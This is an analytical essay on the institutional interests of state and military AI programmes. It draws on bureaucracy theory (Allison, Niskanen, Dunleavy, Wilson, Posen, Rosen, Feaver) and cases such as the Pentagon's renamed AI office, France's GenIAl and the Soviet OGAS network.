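# The institutional interests of state and military AI programmes

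## What it means for a state AI programme to have interests of its own

Governments develop and use artificial intelligence through defence ministries, armed services, research agencies, national laboratories and contractors. Each of these organisations has a budget to defend and staff whose careers depend on it. Economists and political scientists have long studied how such interests can divert a public body from the purpose a legislature or minister created it to serve. The questions for AI programmes are whether this happens, how an outsider could tell, and how it affects the resulting research and weapons.

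It can be hard to tell whether a state AI programme has interests of its own, as a recent name change shows. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office received a logo and a new web address, but Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) says its existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner". President Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to adopt the term, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that his order gives it the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. The new name might help the office at the next budget round, please the president, or serve nobody in particular. To decide between these, we need some idea of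 what an organisation's own interest would look like and what the office's superiors wanted from it.

### Owned, directed and purchased

How much room an organisation has to follow its own interests depends a good deal on who does the work.

In a state-owned programme, a government body does the AI work with its own staff and equipment. France's defence ministry, the Ministère des Armées, has such a programme. In December 2024 it gave its personnel GenIAl, a platform with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, which an in-house centre developed and which runs on the ministry's own infrastructure. GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, hires engineers directly, as a ministry recruitment notice for a specialist in AI agents shows. AMIAD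 also oversees a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, which opened in September 2025 according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. The ministry planned the machine without an internet connection and reserved its maintenance for French citizens with security clearance. The ministry's ownership is still partial, because GenIAl relies on open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run.

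In a state-directed programme, a government body sets the goals and supplies the money, while firms or universities do the work. The Maven Smart System is an example. Palantir built it, and the Pentagon's AI office runs the programme. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control and for combining intelligence. The department's leadership has directed that it become a programme of record, which gives a US military programme its own continuing budget line rather than the uncertain funding of an experiment. Such arrangements can involve large sums. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for integration work on the War Data Platform, another of the office's programmes.

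State-purchased AI involves the state least. A firm develops a product mainly for other customers, and the government buys access to a version of it. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, began with Google's Gemini, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported its expansion to ChatGPT and Grok. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used it, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

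The line between buying AI and directing its development is not always clear. France's framework agreement with the AI company Mistral, signed in December 2025, resembles a purchase, but it is closer to direction because Mistral is to adapt its models with the armed forces' data and build tools for their operational needs. The distinction still matters. An agency that buys chatbots can favour itself in what it buys and for whom, but it has little say over what the supplier researches next, whereas an agency with its own engineers and supercomputer has to find projects that keep both in use.

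### What counts as an institutional interest

An institutional interest is an organisation's lasting preference for its own budget, mission, autonomy or standing. This preference can alter the organisation's choices when it conflicts with the national goal.

"Preference" is shorthand here for the way an organisation's rules about promotion, funding and reporting make some choices easier than others for the people who hold its posts. Budget and mission are fairly plain. Autonomy is freedom from other people's vetoes. Standing is vaguer, though officials notice when they lose it. After the Pentagon moved its AI office to a lower place in the hierarchy in August 2025, Michael Horowitz, a former defence policy official, told Breaking Defense (2025) that "demoting AI" looked risky because the armed services might adopt AI too slowly without a powerful office behind it. That concern is about the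 mission, but someone worried about the office's rank would make the same argument.

LeMagIT reports that the French centre that developed GenIAl gathered its skills in-house to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. That is a good public reason, but the choice also gives the centre more staff and more to do. Institutions very often have an interest in the choices they make, and this does not show that they chose for that reason. LeMagIT goes further about the years before AMIAD, when it says AI projects in the French forces were dispersed and followed the interests of the various corps. But this claim is a single sentence in a trade publication, which gives no example.

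Three other things can look like an institutional interest.

An institutional interest differs from private gain in that it survives a change of staff. An official may steer a contract towards a firm in which he owns shares, or from which he hopes for a job, but that bias should end when he leaves, because his successor owns different shares. Careers blur the distinction somewhat, since an officer who wins promotion by enlarging a programme also gains personally. But that reward comes from the organisation's ordinary rules, which will reward the next officer in the same way.

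An office may also overrate a technology by mistake, because the evidence is thin or because nobody on its staff can judge it. Such errors should fall in both directions, with some offices asking for too much and others for too little, and they should shrink as the evidence improves. Interests push in one direction, so if an office's mistakes always enlarge its budget, error is a less convincing explanation. However, its superiors often cannot tell honest mistakes from self-interested ones. Economists call the one who assigns a task the principal and the one who carries it out, and knows more about it, the agent. Formal theories of why agencies drift from their principals' aims start from this gap in knowledge.

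The last is the wish of a president, a minister or a ruling party. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office new instructions, he said "Speed wins; speed dominates", and told its staff to define measures of deployment speed within 30 days and report on them at least monthly, according to Air University. An office that then rushes its systems into use is following orders. If it still put speed first after a later secretary had asked for reliability, that would suggest an interest of its own. One useful sign of an order is that organisations with different interests behave in the same way. The Marine Corps, which has no stake in the AI office's standing, told its own personnel in October 2026 to write "Super Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An order therefore explains the use of the term, but not everything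 an individual office may have done in response to the renaming.

### Whose goal is the national goal?

All of this assumes a national goal from which a programme could depart, and people disagree about where to find one.

A programme's interests might be found in the statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) links the Pentagon's first central AI office to section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and says its purpose was to "develop, mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use". Statutes have the advantage of stability. When the office's successor moved down the hierarchy in 2025, a defence official told MeriTalk that it would keep all its statutory responsibilities (*DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*). But the wording of section 238 leaves most questions open, including which technologies to develop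 and how mature they should be.

A leader's order is more specific about what the government wants now, but orders change. Trump's order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and security. In June 2026 he signed another that put more weight on protecting government systems against AI-enabled attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this order as framing AI "as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The two goals are compatible in principle, but an office with one budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each. Some orders leave part of the goal to be defined later. *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which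 set up a civilian science programme using the national laboratories' supercomputers, provides for further guidance to keep the programme in line with "national objectives".

The third candidate is public welfare, regardless of what the law requires or the president wants. This sense matters most morally, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether a programme serves itself. People could call every autonomous weapons programme self-serving, or none of them, based only on whether they think the weapons make everyone less safe, without considering the organisations themselves.

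The national goal here means the purpose that the programme's lawful political superiors have publicly set for it, by statute or by order. If a statute and an order conflict, an analyst has to say which of them the programme departed from. A weakness of this definition is that it ignores whether the purpose is wise, so a programme that faithfully pursues a terrible goal shows no divergence. A programme can also use a vague goal such as "dominance" to justify almost any choice, so it is better to judge it against the most specific purpose its superiors have given it.

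A programme's own account of its mission cannot serve as a baseline, because an organisation that can rewrite its own goal can never be shown to have departed from it. Before the renaming, the website of the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, described its job as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". That may well be a fair paraphrase of what Congress and the president wanted, but the office published it and could change it.

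### The four questions

Four questions then apply to any choice that a programme makes:

1. Does the stated goal explain the choice?
2. Does the choice follow lines of budget or jurisdiction?
3. Does it outlast the goal?
4. Does a rival explanation fit better?

A hypothetical case shows how a programme's own interests work. A legislature pays a naval research agency 40 million a year to build an underwater sensor whose software learns to recognise the engines of a neighbouring country's submarines. In the sixth year, the neighbour scraps the submarines and lets inspectors watch. The agency still asks for 40 million in the seventh and eighth years, but now describes the sensor as a defence against smugglers.

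The old goal no longer explains the spending, so the first question is whether the new goal of stopping smugglers does. Smugglers in this region use fast surface boats. In the agency's own trials, the sensor detects one boat in five, while a coast guard radar detects four in five at a quarter of the price. Stopping smugglers is a real public purpose, but it justifies buying radar rather than the sensor.

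On the second question, the radar money would go to the coast guard, and a third of the agency's staff work on the sensor. These facts are only suggestive, because every agency works within its own jurisdiction, usually just as a division of labour. The agency's decision to pass over a better option outside its budget is stronger evidence against it. The third question is easy, since the funding has continued through two budgets after the threat disappeared.

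The fourth takes the most work to establish, because there are at least three other possible explanations. First, the agency may be honestly uncertain whether the neighbour will rebuild. Suppose that rebuilding would take four years, and that the agency could mothball the sensor for 5 million a year and bring it back in two. Mothballing would then be adequate insurance, and uncertainty would not explain the other 35 million. If the neighbour could rebuild in one year, a mothballed sensor would return too late, and full funding would start to look prudent. Second, the agency may lack the skill to compare sound data with radar data. It ought then to welcome an outsider who can, so incompetence is a weaker explanation if the agency refuses to release the trial results. Third, a minister whose constituency contains the sensor factory may have told the agency to keep the line open, in which case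 the agency is following orders and the interest is the minister's.

Institutional interest is the best explanation here because the agency had four years to rebuild, the minister sent no letter, and the trial results were locked in a drawer. If any of these facts were different, another explanation might be better. This is a judgement of likelihood, and more than one explanation can apply at once. For example, if the minister had sent a letter, the agency might have drafted it for him.

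For real AI programmes, the third question is often the hardest to answer because the evidence takes time to appear. The Pentagon's AI office dates from December 2021 and AMIAD from the summer of 2024, so few of their original goals have had time to expire.

### Interests that help

"Institutional interest" is a neutral term here. Some of these interests benefit the public, occasionally by obstructing what its leaders have asked for.

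Professional caution is the obvious one. *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2026, quotes Clark asking whether the military would need a separate effort to test an AI system's results before using it for decisions. A testing office has an interest in the answer being yes, because testing is its mission and the source of its budget. But if a targeting system confuses ambulances with trucks, the country benefits from having such an office, even under a secretary who says that speed wins. Asking the four questions might well show that the office had departed from the secretary's order, but not that the delay was bad. If a statute required the tests, the office would be keeping to the older of its two goals. The same testers could also delay a weapon that was ready, so it helps to ask whether they can name a result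 that would satisfy them.

Armed services such as armies, navies and air forces each have their own budget, careers and traditions, and the rivalry between them is harder to judge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the harm it can do. In March 1948, when the US Air Force and Navy were quarrelling over nuclear bombers, James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, gathered the service chiefs at Key West to settle who would do what. They reached an agreement, but the quarrels continued, and in CSET's account they wasted time and money and created new dangers in command and control. CSET expects new technologies, including AI, to revive the old rivalries.

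But rival programmes also produce alternative designs. The US Navy developed the Sidewinder air-to-air missile at its own laboratory, and the Air Force, which had its own missile, the Falcon, eventually used the Sidewinder as well. If one design has a 40 per cent chance of failing, two such designs that fail independently have a 16 per cent chance of both failing. For an important weapon, that can be worth paying twice. In AI, this independence is doubtful. Two services that each build a target-recognition system on the same company's model, with the same training data, may pay for two programmes and find that both systems make the same mistakes.

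## Why public agencies and armed forces pursue their own ends

The staff of the imaginary naval agency kept working on their sensor after the submarines had gone. Several theories explain why people in their position do this, but they differ on what such people want. Economists have suggested that they want a bigger budget, or one with more slack in it. Political scientists have put more weight on habit and freedom from interference. These motives would produce rather different AI programmes.

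### Routines and bargains

When a government does something puzzling, people usually ask what the country was trying to achieve. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) calls this approach Model I and argues that it often creates the puzzle. In one of Allison's examples, the New York Times asked what objective could explain why the Soviet Union was building an anti-missile system in the 1960s while its relations with the United States were improving. That question assumes that a single actor chose both policies.

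Allison's Model II treats government actions as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures, so what an organisation does today is probably something it already had a procedure for. In his later book *Essence of Decision* (1971), he noted that Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the same pattern as at home, which made the sites easier for American analysts to recognise from the air. On this view, an army whose analysts have always counted vehicles in aerial photographs will first use AI for the same task, even if the software could do something more useful.

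An agency can pursue its own ends out of routine, even if nobody in it wants a larger budget. Routine is therefore a rival explanation to institutional interest, although the two are hard to separate once a procedure has its own staff and funding.

Model III explains decisions as the result of bargaining between officials who have different aims and share power. Allison compares this to a game of chess in which several players control the black pieces. One player moves a black rook in a way that helps lose a black knight. Black gains nothing comparable, but the rook becomes the main guardian of its part of the board. If the model is right, the structure of an AI programme should reflect which offices negotiated it. If three services each have a veto, a plan for one shared system may well produce three separate systems and a committee to coordinate them.

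*Rethinking Allison's Models* systematically critiques Allison's three models and concludes that all of them need substantial reformulation. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis. Model III is especially easy to apply afterwards, since almost any outcome can pass for a compromise. To test it on an AI programme, an analyst needs to know what each office wanted before the decision.

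### The budget-maximising bureau

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked as a defence analyst, assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that the head of an agency tries to maximise its total budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to grow with the budget, and that even an official who only wants to do good needs money to do it. He also assumed that an agency promises a whole programme in return for a lump sum, whereas a firm sells each unit at a price. He developed the argument in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

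Suppose that a legislature pays a military agency to build image-recognition systems for different kinds of ships and vehicles. Let Q be the number of systems the agency delivers in a year, with all sums in millions. The most that the legislature would pay for Q systems is

B = 100Q − 0.5Q²

and the agency's cost is

C = 60Q.

The agency starts with the most useful system, which is worth almost 100, and each later system is worth one less than the one before.

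The legislature does best if the agency adds systems until the next one is worth only what it costs. When the agency has Q systems, an extra one is worth 100 − Q, which falls to the cost of 60 when Q is 40. Forty systems are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, leaving a surplus of 800.

The head of the agency wants B to be as large as possible. B peaks at 5,000 when Q is 100, but 100 systems would cost 6,000, so the agency could not deliver them. The largest budget that covers the agency's costs is where 100Q − 0.5Q² = 60Q, which gives Q = 80. The agency then receives and spends 4,800, leaving no surplus, and has doubled both its output and its budget.

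The agency builds every system as cheaply as it can, so an auditor would find no waste in the ordinary sense. But the last 40 systems cost 2,400 and are worth only 1,600, and that loss of 800 cancels the whole gain from the first 40.

If the cost of each system falls to 40, the agency could afford to build 120, but it stops at 100 because the legislature would pay nothing for the 101st. It receives 5,000 for work that costs 4,000, and Niskanen calls the remaining 1,000 "fat". An agency in this position has no reason to find out the minimum cost of its work, and even less if it expects its funder to cover any losses (a soft budget constraint). This case may matter more for AI, because the cost of a given capability has tended to fall quickly.

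All of this depends on the agency being able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers and hide its costs from the legislature. Suppose the agency offers 79 systems for 4,740, or nothing. The legislature accepts because it gains 39.5, even though it would have gained 800 from buying 40 systems at cost. If the legislature knew that each system cost 60 and could order any number, it would ask for 40. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* states the condition more formally: the result holds only if the agency can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging its sponsor the full value of each successive unit.

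In real budgeting, the alternative to an agency's offer is also rarely nothing. Niskanen (1996), in *A Reassessment*, acknowledges that negotiations usually start from something like the previous year's budget. If the legislature can fall back on last year's 40 systems at 2,400, it will reject the offer of 79. Niskanen considers Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's work on American school districts probably the best evidence for his general theory. Districts whose fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open spent about 15 per cent more per pupil than districts with an adequate fallback. A new AI programme has no previous budget, so a take-it-or-leave-it offer should be most effective when the programme is first set up.

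The 1968 article also predicts that agencies will join their suppliers in putting a lot of effort into promotion, presenting a "requirement" that the country must meet at any cost. It predicts that agencies will want to remove competing agencies too, and Niskanen thought that reformers helped them do this by merging agencies with similar work. When a central AI office absorbs its rivals, the legislature loses its easiest way to learn what the work should cost, even if the merger looks efficient.

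### Slack, oversight and the pleasures of a small office

Niskanen himself came to doubt his original assumption. Weimer, a former student of his, recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) that Niskanen was troubled by how efficient the agencies in his model were. In the most common case they produced too much but wasted nothing in producing it, which did not fit what he had seen in government.

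Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, two economists in Quebec, had suggested a solution in 1974, which was to assume that officials maximise the discretionary budget, the difference between what an agency receives and the minimum cost of its work. Civil service rules prevent officials from taking this money home, so they spend it on extra staff, better equipment and an easier working life. In the example, the discretionary budget, B − C, is largest at Q = 40, so the agency delivers the right number of systems but charges 3,200 for work that costs 2,400. By 1996 Niskanen had adopted this assumption and said that his earlier one should be dropped. In his revised account, politicians also take a share of the discretionary budget, for instance by steering jobs and contracts to particular places.

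The two versions predict different AI programmes. An office that maximises its total budget would field too many systems. One that maximises slack might field few but keep idle computers and a large staff, and it would guard its cost data carefully. Niskanen thinks the motive to maximise the total budget may be stronger in the armed forces, where officers can usually win promotion only within their own service and so have more reason to want it to grow.

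The most serious objection is that the legislature in the original model hardly does anything. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) keep the budget-maximising official but add a committee that tries to get good value. The committee pays a fixed price per unit and decides how many to buy. In the example, it would buy 100 − p systems at a price of p. A price of 50 would bring the agency its largest budget but would not cover its costs, so the agency quotes 60. The committee then buys 40 systems and the legislature keeps the whole surplus of 800, which is the best possible result even though the official still wants to maximise the budget.

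The size of the programme also depends on whether the agency knows what the committee would pay before it quotes a price. Suppose each system costs only 40, so that 60 systems would be best. An agency that knows the committee's valuation quotes 50, sells 50 systems and keeps 500 in slack. The programme is then too small, whereas Niskanen feared it would be too large. If the committee keeps its valuation secret and asks for the agency's figures first, the agency does best in Miller and Moe's model by reporting its true cost, and the committee buys 60.

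Hiring a firm instead would not necessarily help. With a cost of 60, a profit-seeking firm that was the only supplier and knew the committee's valuation would charge 80 and sell 20 systems. This is a reason to look closely at state-directed programmes that depend on one contractor.

Miller and Moe's defence example is the choice of an aircraft to support ground troops. Congress had a price for each candidate, such as $4.6 million for the Harrier, and could order as many as it liked. It is much harder to define one unit of AI research, or to decide whether an updated model counts as a second system, than to count aircraft. Niskanen's picture of the uninformed sponsor may therefore fit AI programmes better than it fits aircraft.

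Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, questioned whether senior officials want large budgets. He introduced an alternative in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985) and developed it into the theory of bureau-shaping in a 1991 book. Much of an agency's budget may go straight to contractors or other public bodies, and its senior staff have to manage that money but get little benefit from it. Dunleavy argued that they would rather run a small office that does interesting policy work close to ministers. From 1988, British governments moved much routine administration from the central departments into separate agencies, and his theory explains why senior civil servants might have been content with this. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, also criticises the early models for assuming that legislators and ministers know so little.

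An AI office that behaved in this way would keep strategy, standards and promising experiments for itself and outsource data cleaning, maintenance and user support, even if this shrank its budget. Outsourcing is therefore weak evidence that an agency is not serving itself.

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often prefer autonomy to money. Under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, the FBI long avoided drug enforcement. The work would have brought more agents and a bigger budget, but also a risk of corruption and overlap with other agencies. On this view, an armed service might turn down a well-funded joint AI programme to avoid sharing its data or letting another service set the technical standards.

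Wilson also described how an agency's work affects what its managers can supervise. Managers in a peacetime army can see what soldiers do, but only a war would show whether it works. Such organisations tend to manage by what they can see. In AI, they can see the number of users and the speed of deployment, but mostly not the quality of decisions in combat. Economists study the resulting distortion as a problem of multitask incentives, and it can occur even when everybody involved shares the national goal.

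### What the budget studies found

Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, collected two decades of appraisals of Niskanen's theory. Weimer calls the overall record "mixed".

Thomas McGuire's *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) was an early direct test of Niskanen's theory. If the theory was right, demand for public services should appear elastic, so a rise in unit cost should reduce total spending on them. The theory also implied limits on how public employers would respond to the cost of labour. McGuire found that existing research supported neither prediction. In 1996, Niskanen wrote that the evidence on elasticity generally favoured him, but admitted that it was inconsistent and could not settle the matter.

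The growth of government is weaker evidence that agencies pursue their own ends than it may seem. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites an estimate by Thomas Borcherding that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth in the public sector. Agencies could be responsible for some of the other half, but so could politicians, unions or contractors. Niskanen points out that real US defence spending rose by 60 per cent in the 1980s without much improvement in the readiness of the forces. But defence money buys more than readiness, and he concedes that he does not know how to divide the waste between politicians and officials. He also cites research finding that officials' salaries depend only weakly on the size and growth of their agencies' budgets, which undermines one of his original reasons for expecting officials to want growth.

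A growing AI budget is by itself weak evidence of who wanted it to grow. An office reveals more about its interests when it has to choose between money and something else, such as control over its own work.

### Officers, civilians and new weapons

These problems are worse in armed forces than in most agencies. An officer usually spends a whole career in one service, and decades may pass before a war tests that service's beliefs. Civilians are nominally in charge, but officers know far more about fighting.

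Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces left to themselves tend to prefer the offensive. An attacker can choose the time and place, so it can follow its own plan rather than react to the enemy's. Offensive operations also justify larger forces and are harder for civilians to supervise. This preference therefore serves the forces' budgets and autonomy, although many officers sincerely believe attack is the best way to win. Posen expected civilians to intervene when a foreign threat became serious, often with help from dissenting officers who had the technical knowledge ministers lacked.

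His best-known case is the Royal Air Force before the Second World War. Its leaders favoured a large bomber force, but in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, pressed them to spend more on fighters, partly because fighters were cheaper. Those fighters defended Britain in 1940. If the argument holds for AI, a service will put long-range strike and independent operations ahead of base defence or logistics until a serious threat leads civilians to intervene.

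Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that peacetime innovation comes mainly from respected senior officers who create a new path to promotion for younger ones. In his view, rebels tend to fail because their colleagues distrust them, and civilians can seldom take the place of senior officers. His model was Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921 to 1933 and worked to ensure that pilots could reach high command. An ambitious young officer could then choose aircraft over battleships and still hope to become an admiral. Such change is slow because a lieutenant takes many years to rise to that rank.

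Rosen explains the same British fighters differently, tracing the air defence system back to the First World War and to the air force's own work between the wars. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command in 1940, had previously run the service's research and was hardly an outsider. The two accounts differ partly because they explain different achievements. Inskip's intervention helps to explain how many fighters Britain had, while the officers' earlier work helps to explain why it had a system that could direct them. The American case does not fit Rosen's theory perfectly either. Civilians helped to build the promotion path in 1926, when Congress passed a law reserving the command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation.

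The order of events in a military AI programme can help show whether Posen or Rosen is right. If Posen is right, a service should change course after ministers or legislators press it to. If Rosen is right, senior officers should already have begun to promote AI specialists, and a programme that civilians impose without such promotions should fade when those civilians lose interest. It takes longer to develop colonels who know how to use drones than to order the drones.

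Neither theory explains much about forces that want to change but cannot. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, the former official who criticised the demotion of the Pentagon's AI office, argued that how a military innovation spreads depends on its cost per unit and how much an organisation must change to use it. Such change is hardest for old organisations that define their mission narrowly and rarely experiment. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and reorganisation, and few navies mastered them. AI may cost less, because forces can buy commercial models, but still require painful changes to training and command. CSET quotes the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, which similarly concluded that the Pentagon has "an innovation adoption problem" rather than an innovation problem.

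A service that adopts AI slowly may be protecting its pilots' jobs or, on Horowitz's theory, may lack people who can maintain the software. If it lacks people, extra instructors and engineers should speed adoption. If the service receives them and assigns them to other work, job protection becomes a more likely explanation for the delay.

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) is about obedience rather than innovation. Civilians are the principals, the military is the agent, and officers choose between "working" and "shirking". Shirking here includes energetic work on something that civilians did not ask for. In a simplified version of his model, officers follow an unwelcome order when

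G < p × L

where G is what they gain by doing things their own way, p is the chance that civilians catch and punish them, and L is the loss they would then suffer. If G is 10, p is 0.2 and L is 40, the expected loss is only 8 and they shirk. Closer monitoring that raises p to 0.3 makes it 12, and they comply.

AI could make it harder or easier for civilian leaders to tell whether the armed forces are doing what they asked. A minister may be unable to tell whether six more months of testing are prudent or a way to kill a project, but software can keep detailed records of who used it and when. Feaver holds that civilians are entitled to make mistakes, so in his terms an officer who quietly blocks a foolish AI order is still shirking.

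Feaver's account is compatible with both Posen's and Rosen's, since officers may innovate without orders or resist good ones. Other theories predict opposite behaviour in the same situation. Niskanen's original theory predicts that an office offered more money for routine work will accept it, while Dunleavy's predicts that the office will try to pass the work on. The table lists what to look for.

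| Theory | Prediction for an AI programme | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allison, Model II: routines | The first uses of AI copy tasks that the organisation already performs | It drops an old task because AI makes a different one more useful |
| Allison, Model III: bargaining | The design divides along the lines of the offices that negotiated it | A single design prevails at the expense of a powerful office |
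| Niskanen, original version | The agency seeks more systems than users need and resists rival suppliers | It gives up money when demand falls, or welcomes a cheaper rival |
| Niskanen, revised version, after Migué and Bélanger | Costs and staffing exceed what the output needs, and the agency hides its cost data | It publishes its costs and returns savings |
| Miller and Moe: active sponsors | Excess shrinks when legislators can compare prices and choose quantities | Excess persists under informed oversight |
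| Dunleavy: bureau-shaping | Senior staff keep policy work and pass routine work to others, even at a cost to the budget | They fight to keep routine operations |
| Wilson: autonomy | The agency refuses money that comes with shared control | It accepts a joint programme that a rival leads |
| Posen: offence and civilian intervention | Services favour strike systems until a serious threat leads civilians to intervene | Officers put defensive AI first without outside pressure |
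| Rosen: promotion paths | AI units last only where their officers can reach senior rank | A lasting change occurs without new routes to promotion |
| Horowitz: adoption capacity | Forces that experiment adopt AI faster, and money alone does little for the others | Rigid forces adopt it just as fast once they have the money |
| Feaver: monitoring and punishment | Compliance with unwelcome orders rises when civilians can detect and punish shirking | Behaviour stays the same when monitoring or penalties change |

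## Two civilian programmes: the Soviet OGAS network and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Posen, Rosen and Feaver all wrote about armed forces. If institutional interests came mainly from the conditions of military life, they should matter less in civilian ministries. Two civilian programmes left enough evidence to test this. From 1959 Soviet scientists proposed a computer network to run the planned economy, but the state never built it. In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a project to build computers that could reason, and the project stayed with specialised machines for a decade while the market moved to ordinary ones.

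### Spare time on army computers

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, set production targets for the economy, and a separate body allocated supplies. *The Communist Internyet* (Santos Junior, 2024) describes how their instructions often clashed and some factories had quotas they could hardly meet. In January 1959 Colonel Anatoly Kitov, the deputy director for science at the defence ministry's Computer Centre No. 1, wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposing that computers take over much of economic management. Khrushchev apparently never read the letter, but his aide Leonid Brezhnev approved it. That October Gosplan got its own computing centre, which came to employ about 1,200 people, though its reports often contained only part of the planned calculations.

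Later that year, Kitov made a second, more ambitious proposal for a network of underground computer centres. It would serve the armed forces in wartime and civilian planners in peacetime, when the military would have little use for it. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* (2015) reports that the military did not want to combine military and civilian functions at its facilities. A colleague recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov* that the party expelled Kitov and he lost his post in 1960. The army later discharged him.

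An organisation that mainly wanted money should have liked this plan, because more users would have justified more computers. The refusal better fits Wilson's view that agencies will forgo money to keep control. But a general could reasonably worry about letting civilian planners into secret centres, or about having to remove them if war began. Kitov's punishment is also hard to interpret, because his proposal criticised the defence ministry's leaders for introducing computers too slowly, and they may have objected to that more than to sharing the computers.

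### Glushkov's network and its rivals

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. (Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, covered much of what people now call AI.) His plan became known as OGAS, a Russian abbreviation for a nationwide automated system for collecting and processing economic information. Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* describes the 1964 design, which had one computer centre in Moscow, 200 centres in other large cities and about 20,000 local terminals, all exchanging data in real time over existing telephone lines. If a steelworks fell behind, planners could see it at once and adjust the targets of the factories waiting for its steel. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments.

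The OGAS proposal affected three powerful bodies. The Central Statistical Administration collected economic data, Gosplan used the data to write plans, and the Ministry of Finance controlled the money. Whichever of them ran the network would see what the other two were doing.

Accounts differ on which side the statisticians took. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* places the project under the Central Statistical Administration and attributes its failure mainly to infighting with Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister. But Glushkov's memoirs, which Bodrova and Kalinov cite, name the statisticians among his main opponents, along with Gosplan and Garbuzov. These accounts can both be right, because Glushkov recalled that the statisticians fought the 1964 design, which would have ended their control over much of the data collection, and that the government then gave them the design to revise. The statisticians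 would have been an odd choice on technical grounds. According to Statmuseum's *The Results of Two Decades*, they were only beginning to process bulk data by computer in 1970, with ten machines that other agencies had provided.

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, considered the matter at the end of September or on 1 October 1970 (sources give both dates). Brezhnev, by then the party leader, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were both absent. According to Glushkov, Garbuzov praised a simpler use of computers he had seen on a poultry farm near Minsk, where a machine switched the lights and music on and off and the hens laid more eggs. The historian Benjamin Peters, whose *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) is the fullest account in English, repeats a rumour that Garbuzov had already threatened to sink the project if the statisticians kept control of it. The meeting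 left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to a review of Peters's book on Danny Reviews.

The Politburo approved a department for computing within the State Committee for Science and Technology, and a research institute on management. Neither had the authority to make ministries share their data. A 1966 decree had already made each ministry responsible for its own computer systems, and the next year the government set a target of 574 systems, with 28 for whole branches of industry, 301 for individual enterprises, and the rest for controlling production processes. In 1971 the party congress endorsed more local systems of this kind. A factory's computer might now send data to its own ministry, but it usually could not exchange data with a supplier under another ministry, which OGAS was supposed to make possible.

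### Infighting or scarcity?

Peters blames the ministries. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* (Hutchings), he speaks of "conflicting institutional interests" and describes the Soviet state as an informal "heterarchy", a system in which no settled ranking decides who gives way. He argues that the first global networks emerged because American capitalists behaved like socialists, with the state paying and researchers cooperating, while Soviet socialists competed like capitalists. In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) similarly argues that the reformers wanted to change the government with a tool whose uses the government would define, so they needed the consent of the officials whose power the tool would reduce.

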